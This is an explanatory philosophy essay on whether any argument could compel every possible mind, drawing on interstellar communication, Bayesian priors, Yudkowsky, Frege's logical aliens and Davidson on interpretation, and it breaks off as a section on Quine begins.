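# Can an argument convince any mind? Reasoning and communication without shared human assumptions

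## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Could any argument, proof or message convince a reasoner whose evolution and culture had nothing in common with ours, or even make sense to it? This question belongs to epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), logic and the theory of communication. A mind, or reasoner, here means any physical system that takes in information, forms something like beliefs and acts on them. Much of the literature discusses extraterrestrials because they are the clearest example of minds with no human inheritance, though nobody has yet found one.

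Suppose a radio telescope picks up a long series of pulses from a planet orbiting another star. The senders share no ancestor or history with us, and their bodies are unlike ours. Their message includes what they regard as a proof. It starts from statements they take to be true and moves in small steps to a conclusion they expect any competent reader to accept.

Humans do something like this with one another across long periods of time. *Cognitive Foundations of Interstellar Communication* (Dunér, 2011) discusses Michael Arbib's remark that we are already receiving messages from intelligent civilizations of the past, in the writings of Euclid and Newton. According to Dunér, a historian of ideas, we can follow Euclid because we share his evolutionary history and cognitive equipment. The receivers of the radio message don't have that help. They must first realise that it is a message, which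 takes more than noticing regularity in the signal, because they have to see that someone meant them to understand something by it. Only then can they start to work out what it means.

### What the two sides may fail to share

The most obvious gap is language. Signs get their meaning by convention, and Dunér points out that even aliens with exactly our mathematics would probably express it so differently that neither side could tell what the other was referring to. The two sides may also differ in their rules of inference, the patterns a reasoner follows in drawing a conclusion from other statements. Dunér thinks we cannot assume that extraterrestrials reason as humans do, so a reader may not see why a step follows when the senders found it too obvious to spell out.

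The parties may also have different starting beliefs. A reader who has mastered the notation and accepts every step can still reject a premise or doubt that the senders are honest. Lastly, the parties may have different goals. The senders may want a reply while the receivers want to stay hidden. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, predicted that humans and aliens would be able to converse, but only if the aliens had a motive to cooperate.

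Any of these gaps can occur without the others. Two mathematicians from different countries may have no language in common and still accept the same proofs. Opposing lawyers speak the same language, reason by the same rules and have the same documents, but want different verdicts.

Computer scientists had already studied some of these gaps separately when Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, who sends a radio transmission to a human, Bob. The standard theory of communication, as Juba and Sudan describe it, ignores the meaning of messages. In the theory of communication complexity, Alice and Bob exchange messages to compute something together, and they share a language from the start. The theory of interactive proofs is closer to the alien case. In that theory, Bob questions a more powerful Alice whom he does not trust and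 has to check her answers, but the two still agree on what the words mean. In Juba and Sudan's version, Bob does not understand Alice at first, though he need not distrust her.

### Being understood, being believed and moving someone to act

Success, too, can mean several things. Suppose one passage of the radio message predicts that a certain star will dim in ten years. The passage is understood if astronomers on Earth work out what it predicts, believed if they come to expect the dimming, and acted on if someone books a telescope for the date. An astronomer could easily understand the prediction but think it false.

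In *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver drew a related distinction between the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately, the semantic problem of conveying the desired meaning, and the problem of affecting conduct in the desired way. His scheme has no separate level for belief, but we need one here because a stranger's proof is first an attempt to change what the reader thinks, whatever the reader goes on to do.

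People can also act on a message before they understand it. Dunér suggests that people who received an alien signal might begin by sending it back, long before they understood it, in the hope of starting an exchange of imitations. It can be hard to tell whether two speakers have understood each other. Juba and Sudan describe two speakers using a faulty dictionary that swaps "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", and other such pairs. Unless something outside the conversation exposes the swap, the whole exchange will make sense to both speakers. Juba and Sudan conclude that we have to accept an interaction as a success if we cannot tell it apart from one.

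### Valid arguments and convincing ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not anyone accepts it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time machine, and the conclusion is that every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid, but it will convince nobody because both premises are false. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises sound. Most of them hold that validity depends on form alone, so any argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C" is valid.

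Whether an argument is convincing depends on both the argument and the person who encounters it. The word "argument" can mean a structure of premises and conclusion or the activity of arguing with someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) treats validity as a feature of the structure and persuasiveness as a feature of the activity, so whether good arguments persuade is largely an empirical question. Good arguments often sway people in controlled experiments, but convictions about politics, religion or morals, which people treat as part of who they are, may be much harder to change.

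Even among humans, whether an argument is valid doesn't always match whether people accept it, including when their only task is to judge whether the conclusion follows. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential experiment by Evans and colleagues. Some participants read that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, but not that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows the second conclusion is true. The table gives the share of arguments of each kind that participants called valid.

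| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, then, an argument's validity made no difference to people's verdicts. But Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, people told valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well whether or not the conclusion was believable, so one should not infer that belief destroys the ability to reason. Believable conclusions did make people readier to answer "valid" in general. The reanalysis also found signs that the effect of belief varies with a person's reasoning ability.

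A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept on encountering it. This is a far stronger property than validity, which is defined without reference to minds, so a flawless proof could still fail to be universally compelling. Whether any argument is universally compelling depends on which minds count as possible.

### Which minds count as "any mind"

In the widest sense, "any mind" means any mind that matter could form under the laws of physics, even if nobody has ever built it and it is not good at anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this sense in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences about "all physically possible minds".

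Minsky meant a smaller class. He declined to define intelligence precisely and used the word in its usual sense, "the ability to solve hard problems", such as those a species must solve to build spaceships or communicate over long distances. He excluded coral animals, although they build on a larger scale than the builders of the Pyramids did, because evolution solved their problem for them, extremely slowly, and they cannot use their machinery to solve a wide range of new problems.

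One can also limit the question to minds that evolved. Minsky did this too when he wrote about what an evolving intelligence is bound to find in its search for useful ideas, and Dunér treats extraterrestrials throughout as organisms adapted to a planet. This class only partly overlaps with the class of successful problem-solvers. An oriole evolved but cannot learn to solve new hard problems in Minsky's sense, while a designed machine might solve them without having evolved.

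The answer may depend on which class of minds we consider. If physics allows a reasoner built to reject any proof longer than three lines, and if that reasoner counts as a mind, then a four-line proof does not convince every possible mind. But such a reasoner might never evolve by natural selection or build a radio receiver, so the same proof could still convince every evolved mind, or every mind that builds a radio receiver. The radio message example covers only minds that build receivers, since anyone who picks up the message has already built one.

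People can make a claim about all minds true by refusing to count the exceptions as minds. In another essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complains about people who declare that a mind that works differently from theirs is "by definition" not a mind. The broad definition given at the outset does not settle every borderline case, but it does not require a mind to agree with us.

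### Rules, priors and machines

A simple rule of inference is modus ponens, which takes a reasoner from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". An astronomer might believe that a signal comes from a satellite, and that if it does, its source will drift across the sky. She uses modus ponens when she concludes that the source will drift. The rule depends only on the form of the statements, so it works equally well for statements about tides or taxes.

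Much reasoning deals in likelihood instead of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a theory on which belief comes in degrees, called credences, which behave like probabilities. A reasoner's prior consists of the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence in question. Bayes' rule states what the probability of a hypothesis H should become once evidence E arrives:

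P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

A barrel holds twelve balls, either nine red and three white or three red and nine white. A reasoner who thinks the two equally likely draws a red ball. The chance of drawing red is 3/4 from the mostly red barrel and 1/4 from the other, so the probability that the barrel is mostly red becomes (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4), which is 3/4. A second reasoner, who started with a probability of only 1/10 that the barrel was mostly red, sees the same ball, applies the same rule and arrives at 1/4. Both now think "mostly red" is more likely than they did before, but they still disagree about which barrel they probably have.

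Two reasoners with different priors can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel. One reasoner now gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red and another gives it 2/7, and both have followed Bayes' rule. This can happen if the barrel started with twelve balls and none was put back. If the first reasoner began by treating every possible number of red balls, from none to twelve, as equally likely, the rule gives 5/7. If the second was certain from the start that there were six of each colour, two of the remaining seven must be red. Before the first draw, both would have put the chance of red at one half.

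Bayesians disagree about whether either prior is better than the other. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, by which they roughly mean that it spreads probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

The last two ideas come from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed rule determines what the machine prints, whether and in which direction it moves, and which state it enters next. On a blank tape, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses only two rules. In state 1, the machine prints 0, moves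 right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves right and enters state 1. It therefore prints 010101 and so on without end.

A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other, given a suitable description of it. Turing devised a code that turns any machine's rules into a string of letters, and the letters into a number. In this code the second rule of the example becomes DAADDCRDA, or 311332531. The universal machine's tape holds the coded rules in one part and a running record of the imitated machine's state and tape in another. The machine finds the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, carries it out by writing the next entry, and starts again. Given the two rules above in code, it will also produce 010101.

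Most computer scientists accept that every computable function can be computed by some Turing machine. If so, one universal machine can run every possible program, and if minds work by computation, every possible reasoner corresponds to a program that machine can run. Turing's code for describing programs is one of many that would work, and the length of a description depends on the code.

### Five views

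Five views have shaped the discussion of what an argument or a message can do across such differences. Yudkowsky holds that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind would not accept it. Others hold that a being whose basic laws of inference contradicted ours would not be thinking, so every thinker already shares our logic. Minsky holds that nearly all evolving intelligences will find the same few simple ideas, including arithmetic, because nothing comparably simple serves the same purposes. A fourth view, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is that all reasoners have a common starting point in a universal prior, which gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. Juba and Sudan propose that two parties with no common language can still communicate if one of them has a goal and can check whether the exchange is helping to reach it.

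## The view that no argument moves every possible mind

Yudkowsky's essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* opens with people who cannot accept that a disagreement might last forever, even in principle. They fear that if some possible mind could never be persuaded that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" is only somebody's opinion. Yudkowsky thinks the fear is misplaced, but he argues that such minds are possible, both by counting minds and by describing how to build one that disagrees.

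### Counting minds

The counting argument comes from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which Yudkowsky published the day before. He imagines a map of all possible minds, on which the whole human species fits into a tiny dot because people share one brain architecture. He thinks two designs for artificial minds might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He then considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of exactly a trillion bits, a number about 301 billion digits long.

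One exception refutes a claim that all these minds do something, so each additional mind gives that claim another chance to be false and gives a claim that at least one mind does something another chance to be true. "Argument A convinces every mind" is a claim about all minds, so Yudkowsky infers that for any A, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind does not accept it.

This would follow if each of N minds had an independent probability p of rejecting A. The probability that they all accept it would then be (1 − p)^N, which is practically zero for N this large, even if p is one in a trillion trillion. But a mind's verdict depends on how the mind works, and all the minds might have something in common that makes them accept A. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the same reasoning would make us doubt that every number from one to a trillion is positive, because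 each number is another chance for that claim to be false.

Some universal claims about minds are also true. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If minds work by computation, none of Yudkowsky's trillion-bit minds can do this either.

The count therefore shows nothing about a specific argument unless we already have some reason to think a mind could reject it. It is still a fair warning to anyone who expects agreement only because they cannot imagine dissent. Yudkowsky thinks people make most claims about all minds this way, by imagining what they themselves would do in the mind's place. His wording also leaves room for exceptions, since he says that somewhere there is a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine". We therefore need to know whether a mind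 can consistently reject a good argument.

### Building a mind that dissents

Yudkowsky's second argument tries to show that, for any argument, there could be a mind it doesn't move. Every belief or decision has to happen in some physical system. If one system responds to an argument in a certain way, he reasons, it should be possible to specify another system that also obeys the laws of physics but responds differently.

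Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. He then imagines a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. When the transistor would output +3 volts, a little grey man climbs out and sets it to −3 volts, which signals dissent. Anyone who thinks the argument must convince the second mind too has to suppose, Yudkowsky jokes, that a little blue woman whom nobody built into the system appears and strangles the grey man.

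We can argue for this view without counting possible minds. For any argument A and any mind that accepts it, we can describe a second mind that doesn't. This does not imply that most minds reject A.

One might object that the copy does not really disagree. Another commenter imagined an upload, a working copy of their own mind in a computer, attached to a voice-recognition device. Whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue, the device resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing "is the sky green". The commenter would call the upload a mind but would not count the device as part of it. By the same reasoning, the grey man only stops a mind from saying that the argument has convinced it.

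The objection works if the grey man changes only what the mind reports. It is much weaker if he changes the beliefs the mind forms, and therefore what it expects and does from then on, because it is then hard to say which parts are the real reasoner and which are interference.

On Yudkowsky's account, a mind is a running program, with no separate self behind it that could overrule the program. He thinks people believe in universally compelling arguments because they picture such a self, a reasonable "ghost in the machine" that reviews the program and corrects its mistakes. If it existed, the right argument would persuade it whatever the program was like.

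Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments" and not of arguments. That is slightly too strong, since the same geometry student can accept one proof and reject another because the proofs differ. Whether an argument compels depends on both the argument and the mind, so we still cannot tell from the argument alone whom it will convince. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel every human with an undamaged brain, though he considers this philosophically very different from compelling every possible mind.

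### Two reasoners and a barrel

The grey man is a device that someone installed to dissent. In Yudkowsky's barrel example, two reasoners disagree without any such device. After four red balls and one white ball are drawn from the barrel, one reasoner gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red and the other gives it 2/7.

The first figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession. If R is the number of red balls drawn so far and W the number of white, the rule is:

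P(next ball is red) = (R + 1) / (R + W + 2)

With R = 4 and W = 1 this gives 5/7. Zabell (1989) sets out the derivation. The reasoner assumes that each ball is red with some fixed but unknown probability p, and initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of drawing four reds and then a white is the average of p^4(1 − p) over those values, which is 1/30. The probability of the same five balls followed by another red is the average of p^5(1 − p), which is 1/42. Dividing the second by the first gives 5/7.

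For the reasoner who is certain that the barrel began with six balls of each colour, the formula is:

P(next ball is red) = (6 − R) / (12 − R − W)

This gives 2/7. A comment on Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007) contains a stranger route to the same figure, which is to turn Laplace's rule upside down:

P(next ball is red) = 1 − (R + 1) / (R + W + 2) = (W + 1) / (R + W + 2)

A reasoner who uses this formula expects red less after each red ball, without any belief about how many balls the barrel holds. Such a reasoner can still obey Bayes' rule, because a prediction rule like this one can be turned into a prior, as Yudkowsky's essay explains. To find the prior probability of a whole sequence, we multiply together the probabilities that the rule gives to each ball in turn. For red, red, red, red, white, the upside-down rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 5/6, which is 1/144.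 If the next ball is also red, we multiply by 2/7 and get 1/504. Doing this for every possible sequence gives a complete prior. A reasoner who starts from that prior and applies Bayes' rule after seeing the first five balls will give the same 2/7 probability that the sixth is red.

The two reasoners cannot determine who is right from the rules of probability alone. (Whether they would agree after enough draws is a separate question.) If the barrel started with six of each colour, 2/7 is the better answer. In *Inductive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky treats a prior like any other belief. A reasoner learns faster with a prior that fits the world, and may learn slowly or even in the wrong direction with one that doesn't.

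Perhaps being rational requires more than following the rules of probability, and this rules out the upside-down reasoner. One candidate for the extra requirement is exchangeability, which says that a sequence's probability should depend only on how many of each colour it contains, not on their order. The upside-down rule violates this, because it gives four reds followed by a white a probability of 1/144, but a white followed by four reds a probability of 1/45. The reasoner who believes in six of each colour satisfies exchangeability, so requiring it would not remove the disagreement over the barrel.

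Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, explains why we might require exchangeability. If we draw items at random, and an item's colour does not depend on when we look at it, order should not matter. But this is a belief about how the world works, and another mind may not share it. Exchangeability also has a drawback, because a reasoner who is certain that order doesn't matter will never learn from the sequence green, blue, green, blue that the next item will be green.

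### Why an empty mind is not an impartial judge

Yudkowsky thinks we can't avoid the trouble priors cause by removing them all and letting a neutral judge decide. He imagines this judge as an ideal philosophy student of "perfect emptiness", who begins with no assumptions and yields only to good reasons. He thinks this student is the ghost again. Removing everything a mind uses to process arguments would leave a rock, which has no prejudices but can't be convinced by any argument.

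The mathematics of priors supports him. A Bayesian comes closest to having no expectations by giving every possible sequence of observations the same probability. Neth works this out for emeralds that may be green or blue. With two emeralds there are four possible sequences, each with probability 1/4. Two of them begin with green, and only one of those has a second green emerald, so a reasoner who has seen one green emerald still gives the next a probability of 1/2 of being green. With a hundred emeralds, a reasoner who has seen ninety-nine green ones still gives the last a probability of 1/2 of being green. George Boole noticed in 1854 that someone who starts with equal probabilities like these never learns anything from experience.

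There is also more than one way to treat the possibilities evenly. We could treat the possible numbers of green emeralds (none, one or two) as equally likely, instead of the four sequences. Or we could treat the possible numbers of "grue" emeralds as equally likely. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the concept of grue, and in Neth's version an emerald is grue if it is green and we observe it first, or blue and we observe it second. The table shows what each policy gives after one green emerald.

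| What the reasoner treats as equally likely | Probability that the second emerald is green |
|---|---|
| The four sequences | 1/2 |
| The three possible numbers of green emeralds | 2/3 |
| The three possible numbers of grue emeralds | 1/3 |

Grue seems absurd to us, but people who grew up with the concept could define "green" in terms of it and find green just as absurd. Neth says that on the subjective view of probability, there is no objective way to choose between the two concepts.

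Yudkowsky concludes that every mind must start with assumptions, but that some assumptions are better than others. In a comment on *Inductive Bias* he compares sensory evidence to light and a prior to a camera. Nearly all the information in a photograph comes from the light, but there is no photograph without a camera, and some cameras are better than others.

### Mathematics and science as well as morals

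The construction of a dissenting mind works for arguments on any subject, although much of Yudkowsky's essay is about morality, where he argues against the hope that any sufficiently advanced mind will discover the one true morality. An engineer who can build a mind that rejects a moral argument can also build one that rejects Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, or the evidence for the age of the Earth.

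A mind could also reject basic principles of science or logic. Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (July 2008) describes possible minds that think simpler theories are less likely to be true, and that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. He adds that an explanation may not help a listener who does not already use modus ponens, a problem Lewis Carroll had illustrated with a story about a tortoise.

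The lack of a universally compelling argument for a claim does not by itself show that the claim is a matter of opinion, since arithmetic lacks one too. Anyone who denies moral truths on this ground must either deny mathematical truths as well or find some further difference between the two subjects. There may well be one, since moral arguments are often meant to change what a reasoner wants and not only what it believes, but it does not follow from the view that no argument moves every mind. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that validity and objectivity cannot rest on the agreement of all physically possible minds. This seems right at least for validity, which is defined without reference to minds.

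### Limiting the claim to minds that can cope

Several commenters replied that nobody had meant "universal" that broadly. One asked who had ever doubted that irrational minds are possible, and said the serious position is about arguments that would compel any "sufficiently rational mind". Phil Goetz complained that Yudkowsky used "mind" to mean something like any computable function. Goetz thought a mind should be something that controls an agent with goals in the real world, which restricts what the mind can be like, especially if it has to look after itself and compete with others. He suggested that sufficiently intelligent artificial minds might differ from one another less than humans do.

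An animal might believe that all red berries are poisonous and see that the berries in front of it are red, but never conclude that these berries are poisonous. It would probably not live long. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky agrees about the extreme cases, saying that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected past patterns to reverse.

This reply concedes, however, that no argument convinces by its own power alone. If all the minds in the smaller class agree, that is partly because those that would have resisted have died or are excluded by definition. If "sufficiently rational" just means "accepts arguments like this one", the claim is true but uninformative. A test such as surviving in a complex environment avoids this circularity, because we can see which minds pass without knowing which arguments they accept. We then have to find out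 whether all the minds that pass accept a given argument.

Even among minds that cope well with the world, many sound arguments would probably not convince every one. An animal that copes well could be wired to refuse to believe that there are infinitely many primes, and it would still find food and avoid predators as well as before. An argument can therefore be sure to convince all such minds only if rejecting it would seriously damage a mind. Such arguments might include some basic patterns of inference and of learning from experience, but hardly every sound proof in number theory.

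Whether a way of reasoning does damage also depends on the environment. Yudkowsky imagines a world where someone draws a slip of paper from a barrel each day to decide whether the Sun will rise. The barrel holds a limited number of slips that say "Yes", and no slip is put back. Each sunrise would make the next one less likely, so a reasoner who expected the future to be like the past would do worse than one who didn't.

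### Examining our standards by our own standards

If we cannot justify our way of reasoning to a mind that starts from nothing, we may seem to have no right to trust it ourselves. For example, someone might expect the Sun to rise because it always has. That reason assumes that the future will be like the past, which needs a reason too, and every further reason seems to need another.

*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* argues against ending this series with an assumption that nobody may question. Yudkowsky's policy is to question everything using the mind he has, since he has no other. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, he considers how well it has worked, what probability theory offers in its favour, and whether the universe seems to be the kind of place where it would work. He examines his brain in the same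 way. It evolved for life on the savanna, which is a reason to doubt its mathematics, but natural selection would have weeded out brains that were hopeless at learning. These checks rely on the habits he is checking, and he admits that his reasons eventually become circular.

He denies that this is ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose a sheet of paper says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If we could learn about atoms by trusting the sheet, we could discover what the universe is like without observing it. We can explain how a brain that evolved among real objects, and takes in light from them, could come to hold roughly true beliefs, but we can't explain how the writing could have come to match the atom.

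The kind of circular reasoning Yudkowsky accepts can also fail. He says that if the future stopped resembling the past, he would have to doubt the principle that it will. He also allows that a book's claim to be true could deserve some credit if the book had proved reliable about everything else, as with a Bible that contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry.

The weak point is that minds that expect patterns to reverse can also examine their standards by their own standards. When someone asks why they keep using a method that has never worked, Yudkowsky has them reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He says we can tell good loops of reasoning from bad ones "by common sense", but that doesn't help with a mind whose common sense is different. He also raises the worry that most minds generated at random would still be wrong after making all their beliefs consistent,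 and answers that natural selection did not generate us at random. But the evidence for natural selection will convince only someone who already learns from the past in the usual way.

Past success supports ordinary learning from experience, whereas only failure supports the reversed method, because a run of successes would lead its users to expect it to fail next time. We can reasonably count this heavily against the reversed method, but its users have no reason of their own to do so. Yudkowsky accepts this. He aims to get as close to the truth as he can, and he does not think that requires winning an argument with a philosopher who starts from nothing.

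## The view that every thinker must already share our logic

Yudkowsky counts a being that rejects our basic principles of logic as a mind that disagrees with us. An older tradition in philosophy holds that such a being would not be disagreeing with us, because it would not be thinking. If so, every thinker already has the basic laws of logic, and nobody ever needs to supply a stranger with them by argument. (Whether anyone could do so is a separate question, known as the adoption problem.)

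### Frege's unknown type of madness

In the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege asked what we should say if we found beings "whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours" and who therefore often got contrary results in practice too. He answered that we would have discovered "a hitherto unknown type of madness". Philosophers now call such beings logical aliens. *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (Broadview Press, 2011) suggests that the laws they reject might include "if A and B, then A" and "2 + 1 = 3".

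Frege was arguing against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are generalisations about how people think. Logical aliens present no difficulty for a supporter of psychologism, who can say that their laws of logic differ from ours. Conant (1991) reconstructs Frege's case against this attitude in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*.

The case starts from a distinction between laws of truth and laws about what people take to be true. "Every object is identical with itself" is a law of truth. It doesn't refer to people or dates, and it would hold even if everyone denied it. "People in 1893 cannot believe that an object differs from itself" is a claim about human psychology, and a change in our brains could make it false. The distinction resembles the one between valid arguments and convincing ones. Frege thought that psychologism replaces laws of truth with claims about psychology,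 which are about something else.

Frege also held that any true law prescribes how one ought to think about its subject. To be right about moving bodies, for example, one has to think in accordance with the laws of physics. The laws of logic apply to every subject, so they prescribe how one ought to think "if one is to think at all".

That phrase can support two different claims. One is that anybody who breaks the laws of logic makes a mistake, so there could be logical aliens who think but are wrong. The other is that a being without those laws does not think, which rules out such aliens. The second claim can exclude at most a being that never respects the laws, because the people who accepted invalid arguments in the experiment by Evans and colleagues were still thinking.

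### Why disagreement needs some shared logic

Suppose the aliens point at a stone and say something we translate as "this stone is different from itself", while we say that it is identical with itself. Conant presents the supporter of psychologism with a dilemma about whether the two statements conflict.

If the aliens' statement conflicts with ours, the two cannot both be true. That is a principle of logic, and anyone who applies it to both statements is no longer treating logic as a local human habit. If the statements don't conflict, the aliens are only making different noises from us. Their noises and ours then disagree no more than "the moos of two different cows", and we have no reason to think that the aliens are expressing thoughts.

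Psychologism also has trouble accounting for its own truth. Its supporters offer it as a true account of both humans and aliens, but they hold that calling a theory true only means that we cannot help accepting it, and aliens may be able to reject it. To compare the two kinds of mind, the theorist also has to step outside human thinking, which, according to the theory, no human can do.

The dilemma is hard to escape, but it doesn't establish how much logic two parties must share. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a way to prove it, so they reject the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any statement A, either A or not-A is true. Spinelli, in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, points out that neither intuitionists nor their opponents seriously believe that the other side isn't thinking logically. Both sides accept the law of non-contradiction,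 the principle that a statement and its negation are never both true.

Even this limited difference can stop a proof from convincing a competent reader. Here is a short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, we already have an example, because √2 is irrational. If it is irrational, we can raise it to the power √2, which gives √2^(√2 × √2) = √2^2 = 2. Most mathematicians accept this. An intuitionist doesn't, because the first step uses excluded middle and the proof never establishes which case holds. (Intuitionists have no quarrel with the conclusion, which they can prove by giving an example.)

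The logic that every thinker must share may therefore be very weak. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose changes of mind Conant traces, once proposed the principle that not every statement is both true and false. Putnam argued that nobody could give this up for good reasons, because giving reasons already relies on it. But two minds could accept it and still reject most of each other's proofs.

### A hypothesis without a clear sense

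Conant thinks it is wrong even to conclude that logical aliens are impossible, although this seems to follow. We can deny that anyone has run a mile in one minute because we know what it would be like if somebody had. If Frege is right, we have no such understanding of a thought that breaks the basic laws of logic, so we don't know what we are denying when we say that there are no such thoughts.

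Descartes would have disagreed, because he believed that God could have made contradictions true, although human minds cannot understand how. He wrote that we can know this is possible without grasping it, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it. Conant thinks this makes logic look like a boundary with something beyond it. He prefers a view he finds in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, that a sentence is nonsensical because we have failed to give some of its words a meaning, not because it expresses a forbidden thought. Someone may still find a use for the words "logically alien thought", but so far nobody has said what they describe.

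On this account, nobody has given the sentence "there are logical aliens" a clear sense, so it can't be false. This matters for the radio message because, if the sentence were false, we could infer that every sender of a message reasons by our basic laws. But its denial also lacks a clear sense, so we can't infer anything from it.

Sofia Miguens edited *The Logical Alien: Conant and His Critics* (2020), which contains the original essay, eight responses and some 700 pages of answers by Conant. According to Spinelli's review, the central position is that "Is logically alien thought possible?" only looked like a question. Some contributors disagree with Conant. Barry Stroud, for example, doubts both Conant's reading of Frege and the idea that necessary truths can be explained.

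Spinelli objects to an assumption behind the whole debate, that to grasp a thought we must grasp what the world would be like if it were true and if it were false. The philosopher Edmund Husserl rejected this. He distinguished meaningless strings of words, such as "but or home", from meaningful phrases that describe something impossible, such as "round square". We can't see or imagine a round square, but we can wonder whether there are any and explain why there aren't. If "logically alien thought" is like "round square", the hypothesis that such thought exists makes sense but is false.

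Mathematics gives Husserl some support. To prove that √2 is irrational, we suppose that it is a fraction and derive a contradiction, so we must understand a supposition that cannot be true. So a hypothesis can make sense even if it is impossible. But the proof uses ordinary logic to work out what follows from the supposition. If we suppose that the laws of logic are different, it is unclear which laws we may use to draw consequences. Conant's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a being that rejects all our logic than for one that rejects a particular law.

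### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by asking how we come to understand a speaker. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the idea that two peoples might organise their experience with concepts so different that neither could translate what the other said.

Suppose we meet a speaker of an unknown language and can tell only which sentences she accepts as true. Whether she accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what she believes, and we know neither. The same problem arises between people who share a language. A ketch and a yawl are similar sailing boats whose smaller masts stand in different places. As a ketch passes, a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use "yawl" differently from us. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we will probably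 decide that he uses the word differently.

We share no language with the stranger, so we can't work out her beliefs without knowing what her words mean, or work out what her words mean without already knowing a good deal about her beliefs. Davidson argues that we can begin only by assuming that she is right about most things, as far as we can judge. This assumption is the principle of charity, which he writes is "forced on us". For example, if she accepts a sentence when it rains and rejects it when it is dry, we guess that the sentence means "it is raining". We can drop the assumption in particular cases once we can explain how she went wrong, but we need it at the start.

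Anyone we succeed in interpreting will therefore agree with us about a great deal. We can identify her mistakes only against that background of agreement, so we could never judge that her beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours. If we found almost no agreement, we would have no reason to think we had understood her.

Davidson considers whether there could be a language that we could not translate at all. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If a Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that remark correctly.

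Davidson adds an argument about truth. If the Plutonians have a set of concepts that works, most of what they say with it should be true. But to say when a foreign sentence is true, we translate it. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield a statement like this for every sentence of a language, and Davidson infers that we don't understand truth apart from translation. This argument seems weaker than the one from charity. We need a translation to say in English what makes a particular sentence true, but it doesn't follow that a sentence we can't translate is not true.

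Claims that human languages differ radically tend to support Davidson's view. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the outlook built into Hopi, a Native American language, is so alien to ours that Hopi and English cannot be "calibrated". Yet, as Davidson observes, Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

Davidson thinks that if we can't make sense of saying that conceptual schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either, so he does not conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts. Charity requires agreement on most things, but no particular belief has to be shared. We could interpret a stranger who shared nearly all our beliefs but rejected Euclid's proof about primes, or one who accepted that proof but denied that the Earth is old. Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that for any argument there is a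 possible mind that would not accept it.

### Quine's rabbits

Davidson's problem of how to interpret a complete stranger came from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who was less optimistic than Davidson about how much a successful translation establishes. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider had met before. He called this task radical translation.

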